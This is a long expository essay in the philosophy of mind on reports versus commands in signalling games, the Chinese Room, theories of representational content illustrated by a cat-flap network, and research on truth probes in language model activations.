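The difference between reports and commands is a matter of degree. If the thermometer is on the motor but only one day in ten is warm, the motor runs nine times out of ten after a high voltage and one time in ten after a low one. The signal then carries an average of about 0.53 bits of information about the act. The rarer warm days become, the closer this average gets to 1 bit, as in the cold country.

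The command could instead be read as a report about something else. When the thermometer is on the sensor, a high voltage carries 1 bit about whether the door is in the wrong position for the weather. The calculation can't exclude this reading, because the result depends on which features of the world we count. The reason to call the signal a command is that an open door on a cold day and a shut door on a warm day have little in common except that the motor should run.

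### Squirrels that have no time to think

Lewis distinguished reports from commands by asking who has to deliberate. He called a signal a "signal-that" if only the receiver must deliberate and a "signal-to" if only the sender must. If both descriptions fit, the signal is neutral. Huttegger uses "deliberation" for any mechanism that processes inputs and produces an output, even one as simple as a cell reacting to chemical signals.

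California ground squirrels have two alarm calls. They usually give one for predators in the air and the other for predators on the ground, but they sometimes give the "ground" call for a distant hawk and the "air" call for a ground predator that is already close. Huttegger suggests that the calls differ in urgency. When a predator is close, the other squirrels must run for their holes at once, so the call works as a command. The call for a distant predator works as a report, because they have time to decide what to do.

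In Huttegger's model, the sender chooses a signal, the receiver chooses an act, and each chooses whether to deliberate. In one state, the players get a payoff only if the sender deliberates, the receiver doesn't, and the receiver performs the right act. The other state has the same requirements, except that the receiver must deliberate and the sender must not. Each player has 16 possible strategies. The game has 54 equilibria in which neither player chooses at random, but only two are strict. In both, the players communicate perfectly, the right player always deliberates, and one signal is a command while the other is a report. All of Huttegger's simulated populations evolved to one of these two equilibria, about half to each. He also proved that almost every population that starts with all the strategies present ends up at one of them.

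Huttegger then changed the payoffs so that players get half the payoff if they perform the right act but the wrong player deliberates. About 40% of the simulated populations now reached each of the two best equilibria. In the rest, one player always deliberated and the other never did, so by Lewis's criterion they had only reports or only commands. These populations still communicated perfectly but earned an average payoff of ¾. The results show that evolution can produce a division between reports and commands when the payoffs reward one. They don't explain why the payoffs would have this form, and that explanation has to come from facts about hawks and squirrels.

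According to Chen, Franke objects that linguists don't identify imperatives by finding out whether anyone deliberated. Chen notes that this has little force against an account of animal signals. Kevin Zollman objected in 2011 that at Huttegger's best equilibria, every signal still carries perfect information about both the state and the act, so commands and reports don't differ in what they reveal.

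### A coach with two players

Zollman's model, as Chen describes it, has one sender and two receivers who must do different things. For example, a coach might have two tennis players, Ann and Bea. If the opponents attack from the left, Ann should go to the net and Bea should stay back. If they attack from the right, Ann and Bea should swap roles. The coach can send a separate signal to each player.

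The game has two interesting kinds of equilibrium. In an *assertive* equilibrium, the coach sends both players the same signal, in effect "Left!" or "Right!", and each knows what to do. "Left!" carries 1 bit about the attack but, averaged over the players, 0 bits about the act, since one goes to the net and the other stays back. In a *directive* equilibrium, the coach in effect signals "Net!" to one player and "Back!" to the other. The player who receives "Net!" always goes to the net, so the signal carries 1 bit about the act. Averaged over the players, it carries 0 bits about the attack, since Ann gets it when the attack comes from the left and Bea gets it when the attack comes from the right.

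This gives the asymmetry Zollman wanted, but only if we average over the players. Ann knows who she is, so she can work out where the attack is coming from as surely from "Net!" as from "Left!". With only one player and one coach, we would be back in Lewis's original game. Chen adds that Zollman's equilibria contain only reports or only commands, whereas people use both in the same language.

In Chen's own model, a report and a command can have the same content, and a separate part of the message marks which it is, as grammar usually does in human languages. In the barn example, suppose that winter days are always cold but spring days may be cold or warm. The sensor detects the season and the door's position, and sends a separate signal about each. The motor has the thermometer. In winter, the door signal is enough to determine what the motor should do, but in spring the motor also needs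 the temperature. Chen therefore interprets the signal for winter as a command marker and the signal for spring as a report marker.

Simulated players can learn this code by the urn method. About a third of the runs that ended in a perfect code produced one like this. In the others, some parts of the message had no fixed meaning of their own. Chen accepts that we could instead read the "command marker" as a report that it is winter. The barn with its thermometer on the sensor raised the same problem, and Chen suggests that the problem might be smaller in a version where the receiver first decides whether to check the temperature.

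### What a signal contributes to success

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) relies on more than the amount of information. Shea first asks which outcomes count as successes for a system. In simple cases, these are roughly the outcomes that the system produces reliably and that evolution, learning or design has preserved because of their effects. A state has descriptive content if it contributes to success by correlating with some condition, and directive content if it contributes by bringing a condition about.

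When the thermometer is on the motor, a high voltage helps because it correlates with an open door, so its content is descriptive. When the thermometer is on the sensor, a high voltage helps by making the motor run, so its content is directive. In the cold country, a high voltage helps in both ways. Shea's criterion agrees with the calculation in bits here, but it can also explain error. Suppose that dirt makes the sensor send a high voltage whether or not the door is open. The voltage no longer carries information about the door, but it can still *misreport* that the door is open, because the farmer installed the sensor to send a high voltage when the door was open.

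A directive state also has to be more than a cause of behaviour. A cam in an engine determines when a valve opens, so its position carries information about the valve, but it would be odd to call the cam a command. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, notes that philosophers have focused on descriptive content, although neuroscientists regularly attribute content to motor commands too. She asks what makes a state that shapes a system's behaviour a representation. Shea's answer would have to explain why the valve's opening is not the cam's content.

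### Is pain a command?

Philosophers who think pain has content have traditionally held that it represents part of the body as damaged or disordered. In *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, Martínez and Klein (2016) use a signalling game inside the body to argue that pain is mainly a command. As Coninx explains this view, a pain demands a certain action from the person and does not indicate a particular bodily condition.

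In a game of this kind, a signal is more like a command if many different states cause it but the same act follows. Suppose a person's ankle can be in any of 16 equally likely conditions. Eight of them, including a sprain, a fracture and a deep cut, cause the same pain, and she keeps her weight off the ankle whenever it hurts. The pain supplies only one of the log₂ 16 = 4 bits needed to identify the condition, but it determines whether she walks on the ankle.

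The view also explains why pain doesn't seem open to error in the way vision is. A man whose back hurts when there is nothing wrong with it is still in pain. If his pain reported damage, it would be mistaken, but if it commands him to protect his back, the command is unnecessary rather than false. A defender of the traditional view can reply that the ankle pain reports something more general, that the ankle is injured, and that the man's back pain is a false report.

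Coninx (2020), in *Pain experiences and their link to action*, examines which actions pain could command and argues that no imperative content meets imperativists' own standards. Roughly, they need a command that all pains and only pains involve. "Keep your weight off it" suits a sprained ankle, but it is harder to say what command a headache carries. Coninx argues that a mixed view, on which pain also has some descriptive content, doesn't solve the problem. The objection is serious for a theory that identifies pain with a command, but a signal could still work mainly as a command even if other signals carried similar ones.

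### Signals for supposing

None of these accounts obviously explains what Tom did when he supposed that the key was in the box without believing it or wanting it there. Imagine that the barn's motor used a high voltage to calculate how cold the barn would get *if* the door were open. The voltage would not have to match the door's actual position, and it would not make the motor run. In Lewis's game, the players would get no reward for such a signal, so neither learning nor evolution would preserve it. A larger game could reward them when the calculation improved a later decision. But they would still need a reason to interpret the voltage as being about an open door, and the obvious reason is that it reports an open door on other occasions.

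Something like this may happen in rats. *Place cells* in a rat's hippocampus become active when the rat is in particular places, but they can also become active when it is somewhere else, apparently while its brain works out the shortest route. Shea suggests that the activity in this second case may have a content such as "suppose you were at this location". It doesn't seem to be a false report of where the rat is, or a command to go to each place in turn. He also offers an explanation without supposition, in which the activity of one cell has no complete content, but the joint activity of two cells represents that their places are near each other.

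## Whether a computational state can have content of its own

A high voltage from the barn's sensor represents the door as open because a farmer installed the sensor to indicate this. John Searle calls this kind of content *derived intentionality*, because it comes from the people who make or interpret something. Written sentences have it too. The farmer's own belief that the door is open seems different, since it would be about the door even if nobody interpreted it. Searle calls this *original* or *intrinsic* intentionality and denies that a computer's states have it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains. A number in a spreadsheet, for example, represents a company's debts only because accountants use it that way. Many of Searle's critics think that a computer's states could be about things in their own right.

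### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines being alone in a locked room. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing, which he can't read or even tell apart from Japanese. He looks up the symbols by their shapes alone in a rulebook written in English, and sends back the Chinese symbols it specifies. He doesn't know that the sheets contain stories and questions about those stories, or that he is sending back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

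The rulebook stands for a computer program. Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about stories set in restaurants. If a man in the story stormed out because his hamburger was burnt, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although this was not in the story. Some enthusiasts claimed that such programs literally understood the stories. We can state the argument against them as follows:

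1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs the program understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese.
3. Therefore, running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle's diagnosis was that a computer responds only to the form of symbols, their *syntax*, and not to their meaning, or *semantics*. In 1984 he turned this into a more general argument:

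1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves are not enough for minds.

Searle's conclusion allows for thinking machines. He says that brains are machines that think, and that Martians with a different chemistry might think too. He denies only that a machine could think just because of its program. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he sees no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

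In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed Searle's Chinese room thought experiment as science fiction because no program could converse nearly well enough. Language models have weakened that objection, but their fluency doesn't refute Searle, whose argument assumes perfect answers. Asking a model whether it understands doesn't settle the question either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT answered in 2024 that it understood English words, then minutes later agreed that Searle's argument applied to it.

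### The systems reply and the robot reply

According to the *systems reply*, the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rulebook, scratch paper and stock of symbols does. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the stories were about hamburgers. He concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, because it is just a part of him.

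This doesn't follow, because a part of a person may do something that the person can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland replies that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them ourselves. David Cole adds that the answers don't seem to be Searle's. If someone asks Searle in Chinese what he had for breakfast or what he thinks of Mao, the reply won't reflect his breakfast or his politics. Cole suggests that if anyone understands the question, it is a second mind, which exists because the program is running.

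Searle objects that the only reason to believe in this extra understanding is that the answers are good, and whether good answers show understanding is the point at issue. He adds that we could also describe a stomach as processing information, and nobody thinks stomachs understand anything. His critics haven't shown that anything in the room understands Chinese, but they don't have to show this to resist his argument, because it was meant to prove that nothing there does.

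In the *robot reply*, critics accept that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, and propose putting it in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle imagines himself inside the robot, working from a larger rulebook. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and sees only more symbols. He also notes that his critics now concede that thinking involves causal relations with the world as well as manipulating symbols.

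Jerry Fodor replied to Searle that a man shuffling symbols may be the wrong kind of causal link between a robot's states and the world, but it doesn't follow that every causal link is wrong. This seems to be the best answer. The man doesn't know what the symbols are connected to, but on a causal theory of content, a connection to hamburgers could give a state its content even if nothing in the robot was aware of the connection.

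Other critics object that a running computer is more than syntax. Chalmers parodied the general argument in 1996 by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. A program on a shelf does nothing, but a computer running it is a physical system whose states cause other states. Searle responded in the 1990s that computation exists only relative to an observer's interpretation, and that an observer could interpret even the molecules in a wall as running a word processor. His critics answered that if someone had pressed a different key, the computer would have gone into a different state, as the program requires, and the wall would not.

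### Does content require consciousness?

Searle later tied original intentionality to consciousness. According to his *connection principle*, a state can be about something only if it is conscious or could become conscious. He argues from the premise that people think of things in particular ways. A woman who has never heard of chemistry may want water without wanting H₂O, though they are the same stuff. Searle claims that we could not tell which of the two she wants from any description of her neurons firing. In his view, her desire is for water because of how she thinks of it when she consciously wants it. While she sleeps, she has the desire only in the sense that her brain could produce the conscious one.

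Philosophers who believe in *phenomenal intentionality* hold that original intentionality comes from conscious experience. Terence Horgan, one of these philosophers, thinks this is the real moral of the Chinese Room. But many brain processes seem to have content even though they can't become conscious. For example, the visual system estimates how far away a cup is by comparing the images from the two eyes. Nobody can become aware of this comparison, but vision scientists explain some illusions of depth by mistakes in it. Searle accepts that such processes aren't really about anything, and thinks scientists only talk *as if* they were. Others who believe in phenomenal intentionality say that these processes have content in a secondary sense, because they contribute to conscious experience. This fits better with vision science, which otherwise could not explain illusions by unconscious errors.

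Daniel Dennett objects that Searle confuses having content with being aware of having it. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports Dennett. Someone asks a woman for the sum of 5 and 7, and she answers 12, but she consciously experiences hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. Everything that led to her answer was appropriate to 5 and 7. If her experience alone determines what she understood, she misunderstood the question and answered correctly by luck. That seems wrong, since her brain had worked out the right sum.

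### Cats and foxes at the cat flap

If content doesn't require consciousness, we need another account of where it comes from. *Naturalistic* theories explain content by facts that don't involve content, such as causes, effects and history. Suppose a company sells a cat flap with a camera and a small neural network. The engineers trained the network on photographs that people had labelled "cat" or "not a cat". When a cat approaches, an internal state, *K*, becomes active and the flap opens. In one month 200 animals come to the flap: 98 cats, 20 foxes and 82 others, mostly hedgehogs. *K* becomes active for every cat and for two of the foxes, which look like cats in the dusk.

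The owner will complain that the flap mistook two foxes for cats. If she says this only because the company told her that the flap recognises cats, then *K*'s content is derived. For *K* to have content of its own, something other than her interpretation must determine whether *K* was wrong about the foxes.

Chalmers finds two main ingredients in theories of content. *Information* principles tie a state's content to what causes the state, so a state *K* represents cats if it correlates with cats under the relevant conditions. *Use* principles tie content to what the state causes, so *K* represents cats if it leads to behaviour directed at cats.

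Fred Dretske developed the best-known information theory of content. In his strict sense, *K* carries the information that a cat is present only if the probability of a cat, given *K*, is 1. Here it is only 98/100. The probability of a cat *or a fox*, given *K*, is 1, so *K* carries the information that there is a cat or a fox. If that is what *K* represents, it was accurate both times a fox activated it. Whenever something seems to activate a state by mistake, we can add it to the state's content, and the activation no longer counts as a mistake. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because a disjunction is a statement of the form "A or B".

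A less strict measure of information doesn't solve the problem. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) uses *mutual information*, the average number of bits that one variable carries about another, as in the barn. *K* is active for half of the animals, so it can carry at most 1 bit about anything.

| What *K* might represent | Mutual information with *K* | Was *K* wrong about the two foxes? |
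|---|---|---|
| A cat | 0.93 bits | Yes |
| A cat or a fox | 0.64 bits | No |
| A cat or a fox that looks like a cat | 1 bit | No |

*K* carries more information about cats than about cats or foxes, because it did not activate for the other 18 foxes. But it carries the most information about whatever activates it. If we choose the content about which it carries the most information, *K* can never be wrong, like the tree rings that represented whatever conditions produced them.

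Dretske at first proposed that a state gets its content during a period of learning, when a teacher makes sure that it responds only to the right things, and that mistakes become possible afterwards. Networks have a clear end to learning, since their weights usually stay fixed after training. Fodor objected that what *would* have happened during learning matters too. If the training photographs included no foxes, but a fox at dusk would have activated *K* even then, *K* already carried the information that there was a cat or such a fox.

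Fodor's own solution was *asymmetric dependence*, on which *K* represents cats if foxes activate it only because cats do, and not the other way round. Engineers could partly test this by retraining the network. If they trained it until foxes no longer activated *K*, cats probably still would. If they trained it until cats no longer activated *K*, the two foxes probably wouldn't either, because they activated it only by looking like cats. On this theory, *K* misrepresented the foxes as cats.

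The test's result depends on how the engineers break the links. They could train the network to use colour, so that it rejected cats but still accepted reddish animals such as foxes. Fodor could say that this creates a new link between foxes and *K* instead of preserving the old one, but it is hard to state a general rule for telling the two apart. Cats and foxes also activate *K* only by producing a certain pattern of light in the camera. If that pattern stopped activating *K*, neither animal would activate it, but if cats came to look different, the pattern would still activate *K*. Fodor's theory then seems to imply that *K* represents the pattern, and so was not in error when the foxes came, because the pattern was there.

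### What the training selected

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explain content in terms of functions, which natural selection gives to hearts and hens' food calls. Training can take the place of natural selection, since *K* came to respond as it does because this helped the network sort photographs of cats from the rest. So *K* plausibly has the function of detecting cats, and fails to perform that function when a fox activates it.

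Even if training gives *K* a function, we still have to decide how to describe that function. Philosophers often discuss a similar problem about toads, which snap at small things that move like worms, including strips of cardboard. On Millikan's theory, a state in the toad's brain represents food, because snapping feeds the toad only if food is there. On Neander's, the state represents what the toad's visual system has the function of responding to, which is something small and elongated moving in a certain way. The toad is therefore mistaken about the cardboard on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's. Similarly, Millikan could say that *K* represents a cat, because the flap does its job only if the animal is a cat. On Neander's theory, *K* would represent a cat-like shape, so it may have been accurate about the foxes.

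*K*'s content need not be derived just because people labelled the photographs. Parents correct a child who calls a fox a cat, and the child's thoughts about cats are still her own. Dretske came to think that most machines' states are like counterfeit money, which lacks the right history however perfect it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that his theory nevertheless seems to allow content in a machine that gets the right history by learning. The labels do cause a different problem. If the labellers mistook some foxes for cats, the training rewarded *K* for responding to those foxes, and *K*'s function might then be to detect what the labellers would *call* a cat.

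Suppose a random process happened to produce a file with exactly the same weights. According to theories based on history, a flap that used this file would open for the same animals as the original but would have no state about cats, because nothing had selected its states for anything. Some philosophers think this refutes such theories. Others accept the consequence, since a hole in a rock can have exactly the shape of a keyhole without being one.

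### Inference and interpretation

*Inferential-role* theories explain a state's content by its connections to other states. *K* only opens the flap, which is too little to distinguish *cat* from *animal to let in*. In a larger network, *K* might also make the states for purring and miaowing more likely to become active. These connections suit a state that represents cats but not one that represents cats or foxes, because foxes don't purr. If a fox activates *K*, the state for purring still becomes more likely to activate, which is an error.

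But this explanation assumes that we already know which states represent purring and miaowing. If those states get their contents from further connections, the whole pattern might fit some other set of things equally well. It is also unclear which connections matter. One network might connect cats with bad luck and another might not, although both presumably have a state for cats.

*Interpretationists* start with the whole system rather than a single state. David Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and want to work out what he believes, desires and means. As Chalmers explains, Donald Davidson set a similar problem but limited the interpreter to facts about behaviour. Roughly, the right interpretation is the one that makes Karl most reasonable. If the flap's goal is to admit cats, it made two mistakes in a month. If its goal is to admit cats and foxes, it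 made 18, because it shut out most of the foxes. But if its goal is to admit cats and cat-like foxes, it made none, so we can't simply choose the interpretation with the fewest mistakes. Lewis later argued that interpreters should also prefer contents that correspond to natural categories, and *cat* is a more natural category than *cat or cat-like fox*.

Dennett thinks a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts its behaviour. In his view all intentionality is derived, including our own, so people have no special kind that the flap lacks. But attributing beliefs to the flap adds little, because "it opens when *K* is active" predicts its behaviour at least as well. Attributing beliefs to a chatbot may be far more useful, since nobody can predict what it will write by following billions of numbers.

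Chalmers reports that few philosophers now expect either information or use alone to determine a state's content. Information works well for perception but less well for concepts such as addition or democracy, which have no typical appearance. Use works better for such concepts but often leaves several contents possible. He favours a theory in which content depends mainly on information in perception and on inferential role in thought.

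### What a language model's states are about

A model trained only on text is connected to cats through the people who wrote that text. Some critics doubt that such a model represents anything. They compare it to a *look-up table*, which stores an answer for each question and retrieves it. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, has no entry for 13 × 12.

Yetman argues that language models sometimes do more than this. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature if four conditions hold. The state must carry information about the feature, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must make the system capable of *robust* behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. Finally, the state must help cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets these conditions for the city's streets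 when someone uses it to find her way. The map also carries information about the ink at the printer's factory, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing she does with the map depends on that information.

In one of Yetman's examples, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a language model 60 examples that paired numerical codes for colours with the colours' names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among the model's three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the codes and names were paired at random. They then rotated the colours, so that each code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same, and the figure was 36%. The model is unlikely to have memorised the rotated pairs, so it had probably learned something about how colours are related.

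Critics may answer that the model is a fuzzier lookup table that groups similar inputs and gives them similar outputs. Yetman replies that a system that sorts new inputs by their features is already using representations of those features. This seems right, but it makes the claim that models have representations fairly modest. Yetman also accepts that models sometimes retrieve memorised text, and that behaviour alone can't show whether a model is retrieving text or using representations.

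These conditions don't solve the disjunction problem, because *K* could meet all of them both for "cat" and for "cat or cat-like fox". Yetman doesn't require that a representation can be wrong, and deliberately leaves open whether models represent the world or only text. The colour study doesn't settle this either, because the same pattern of relations fits the ordinary names and the rotated ones equally well. The pattern alone therefore can't make one state represent orange and another blue.

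Models receive and produce only text, but it doesn't follow that they represent only text. By the same reasoning, we would see only patterns of light on our retinas. As Yetman notes, cells in the first visual area of the brain respond most directly to such patterns, but the brain uses them as information about objects. A better argument that models represent only text appeals to function, as Butlin and Viebahn did about assertion. Animals evolved vision because it helped them deal with objects, whereas the first stage of a model's training rewards it for predicting the word "cat", regardless of the facts about any cat.

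Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière answer this argument in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They ask how a model's vectors could be *grounded*, or connected to the things they are about. In their view, a grounded state must carry information about the world and have a history of selection that gives it the function of doing so. Text can supply the information, because what people write about cats depends partly on cats. Selection can come from later training, when developers reward a model for answers that people judge to be accurate. An answer about cats then succeeds or fails partly because of how cats are. They argue that a model doesn't need a camera or a body to be grounded, and that adding one wouldn't guarantee grounding.

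Their argument depends on what the later training rewards. People reward answers that seem accurate, so the training may select states that track people's opinions, just as the photo labels may have selected a state that tracks what people call a cat. Opinions are at least facts about the world outside the text, and training on problems with checkable answers depends less on opinions. But a developer's intention to make a model accurate doesn't show that its states have the function of representing facts about cats.

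Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, consider a model's words rather than its internal states. They draw on Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's idea that speakers can inherit a word's reference from other people. Many people have heard only that Giuseppe Peano discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind in fact discovered first. They still refer to Peano when they use his name, because their use of it goes back through other speakers to him. A model's use of the name also goes back to him, through the texts it was trained on. No one alive has met Peano either, so a model's lack of contact with the world doesn't prevent its words from referring.

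To inherit a word's reference, however, a speaker may need to belong to the community that uses the word, and perhaps to intend to use it as others do. It isn't clear whether models have such intentions. The word "cat" in a model's output could also refer to cats even if no state inside the model did, as the word does on a printed page. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument more directly supports the claim that a model's sentences are about the world than the claim that its activations are.

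In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions for representation in informational, causal, structural and teleological theories. But they think that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive. If they are right, a state in a model could represent a cat as being on the mat without the model believing that the cat is there.

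### Content as a gloss

In *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), Frances Egan doubts that there is a deep fact about what computational states represent. She argues that a computational theory describes a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes. In David Marr's theory of vision, for example, one mechanism takes an array of light intensities, smooths it and helps to locate the places where intensity changes sharply. The mechanism could compute the same function in a device for processing sound. When scientists say that the mechanism represents edges, they add a *gloss* that connects the mathematics with the ability they want to explain, in this case seeing.

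An engineer explaining how the flap does its job might say that *K* represents cats. A colleague who wants to know why foxes get in might say that it represents a certain outline. On Egan's view they needn't disagree, because their glosses serve different purposes. *K* misrepresented the foxes on the engineer's gloss but not on her colleague's, and there is no further question about what it really represented.

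Not every gloss will do, however. Nobody could explain the flap by saying that *K* represents Tuesdays. A critic may ask why some glosses work so much better than others unless the better ones describe something real. Egan can answer that the better glosses fit the mechanism's causal connections and its environment, which are real but don't single out one content. Another objection is that investigators' purposes have content too, so explaining all content by those purposes would be circular. This is a serious problem for the view that all content is a gloss, but less serious if the claim covers only the states that cognitive scientists posit.

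### What an experiment could find

Whether anyone could discover by experiment what *K* represents depends on which of these positions is correct.

| Position | What would settle what *K* represents |
|---|---|
| Searle | whether the machine has the causal powers of a brain, which its program can't show |
| Phenomenal intentionality | whether *K* is conscious or contributes to conscious experience |
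| Information | what *K* correlates with |
| Asymmetric dependence | what would activate *K* if some causal links were missing |
| Function | what training selected *K* to do |
| Inferential role | how *K* affects the network's other states |
| Interpretation | which account of the whole system makes best sense of it |
| Egan | nothing beyond the computation, its surroundings and the investigator's purposes |

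If content depends on information, asymmetric dependence or inferential role, experiments could find facts about a network's content, because researchers can measure correlations, retrain networks and alter activations. On Searle's view, such experiments are irrelevant. He considers it an empirical question which physical systems can produce intentionality, but he offers no test to answer it. To apply theories of phenomenal intentionality, researchers would need a test for consciousness, and they have not agreed on one for machines.

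If content depends on function, an experimenter also needs to know a network's history to determine what its states represent, because no measurement could distinguish trained weights from identical ones that arose at random. Developers can keep records of training, whereas biologists have no comparable record of the toad's evolution. Lewis would let an interpreter use activations as well as other facts, while Davidson would allow only behaviour. On either view, two interpretations might fit all the facts equally well, and then there may be no fact about which one is right.

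Even where experiments can find content, a researcher has to compare several candidates for what a state represents. Suppose she trains a probe on a language model's activations, using texts that mention cats and texts that don't. The probe may succeed because the activations carry information about cats or only about the word "cat". To tell these apart, she needs to test the probe on texts about cat burglars and on texts that describe a purring tabby without using the word.

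## Looking for what a language model takes to be true

To find out what a language model takes to be the case, researchers have looked for a mark of truth, something in the activations that differs between statements the model accepts and statements it rejects. A probe that detects cats could show that the model represents cats, but not that it takes anything to be the case. A mark of truth would do roughly what Frege's judgement stroke does on paper. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes it as an internal tag, "true" or "false", that the model uses with other information to determine its output.

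They also explain why the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on language models. An economist can find out which of two things a person thinks is more likely by offering her a dollar if the one she picks turns out to be true. A language model can't receive the dollar and might not care about it. But a researcher can read and change every number in a network, and nobody can do the equivalent with a brain.

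### How to make a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, made truth probes for four models with between 2 and 9 billion weights. Their procedure for one of these, Llama-3.1-8B, is typical:

1. They took 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false, with a label for each.
2. They ran the model on each statement and recorded the activations at the last token, the full stop. In each layer these form a vector *h* of 4,096 numbers. The last token is a natural place to look because the network can draw on all the earlier tokens when it computes this vector.
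3. They trained a classifier on 1,116 of the statements.
4. They tested it on the other 478, and then on statements of other kinds.

The classifier is a logistic one, which computes the probability that a statement is true:

*p* = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Here *μ* is the average of the training activations. For example, if *w* · (*h* − *μ*) is 2, *p* is 0.88, and if it is −2, *p* is 0.12. Researchers call *w* a *truth direction* because statements whose activations lie further along it get higher probabilities.

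A probe with 4,096 adjustable numbers could fit almost any labels for the 1,116 training statements, even random ones, so success on those statements doesn't show that the activations contain anything related to truth. Success on the 478 statements left out of training shows that they contain something that correlates with truth in statements about cities. Testing whether it correlates with truth more generally requires new topics and new kinds of sentence.

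### A method without labels

A researcher can label only statements whose truth she already knows. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore proposed a method that needs no labels and relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They turned each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No". From each text's activations they subtracted the average for all texts with the same answer, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "Yes". The probe then gave the two texts probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, and training made this quantity, the *loss*, as small as possible on average:

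*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises that. If *p*⁺ is 0.9 and *p*⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas two answers of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. The loss is zero if *p*⁺ is 1 and *p*⁻ is 0, but also if *p*⁺ is 0 and *p*⁻ is 1. The method therefore sorts the answers into two groups without determining which group is true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling of the groups gave the higher accuracy.

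Across ten sets of questions and five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues then put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new question. One model, UnifiedQA, began to imitate the errors, and the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that information about the right answer can remain in the activations when the model writes a wrong one.

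The method has a weakness: properties other than truth also pick one answer from each pair. For 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to pick the answers, and each would give a loss of zero if the probe could read it off the activations. A probe that tracked what most people believe would have almost as low a loss as one that tracked what is true. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining difference need not be knowledge. According to the research group EleutherAI, the method's success also varies widely between runs, datasets and models, so finding a good probe may take many attempts.

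### Why negation caused trouble

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements labeled true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". The probes were highly accurate, but Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the statements contained a negation. Accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added statements such as "Penguins cannot fly", even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. They found that Burns and colleagues' probes were also unreliable when a sentence contained "not".

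Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest an explanation in *The Geometry of Truth*. Paris and France are closely associated, but "The city of Paris is in France" is true and "The city of Paris is not in France" is false. A probe that detected close association would be right about the plain statements and wrong about the negated ones.

Marks and Tegmark used a simple probe whose direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, *θ* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" separated in one direction, and those of the form "*x* is smaller than *y*" separated in the opposite direction. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, both separated in the same direction. They took this as evidence that larger models represent truth more abstractly.

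### True, or just commonly written?

A network trained to predict text has an obvious use for information about what people commonly write, and people write many more truths than falsehoods about where Paris is. Suppose a researcher tests a probe on 100 statements:

| | Commonly written | Rarely written |
|---|---|---|
| True | 45 | 5 |
| False | 5 | 45 |

The probe gets 90 of them right. It may detect truth but get one statement in ten wrong, or it may detect without error whether people commonly write the statement. Both explanations predict 90% accuracy, so testing a thousand more statements from the two large groups wouldn't help decide between them.

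The other ten statements would help show whether the probe detects truth or just common sentences. The five commonly written falsehoods might include "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon", and the five rarely written truths might include "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The probe should get about nine of these ten right if it detects truth, and none if it detects common sentences. A score of five would suggest that it responds to a mixture of the two.

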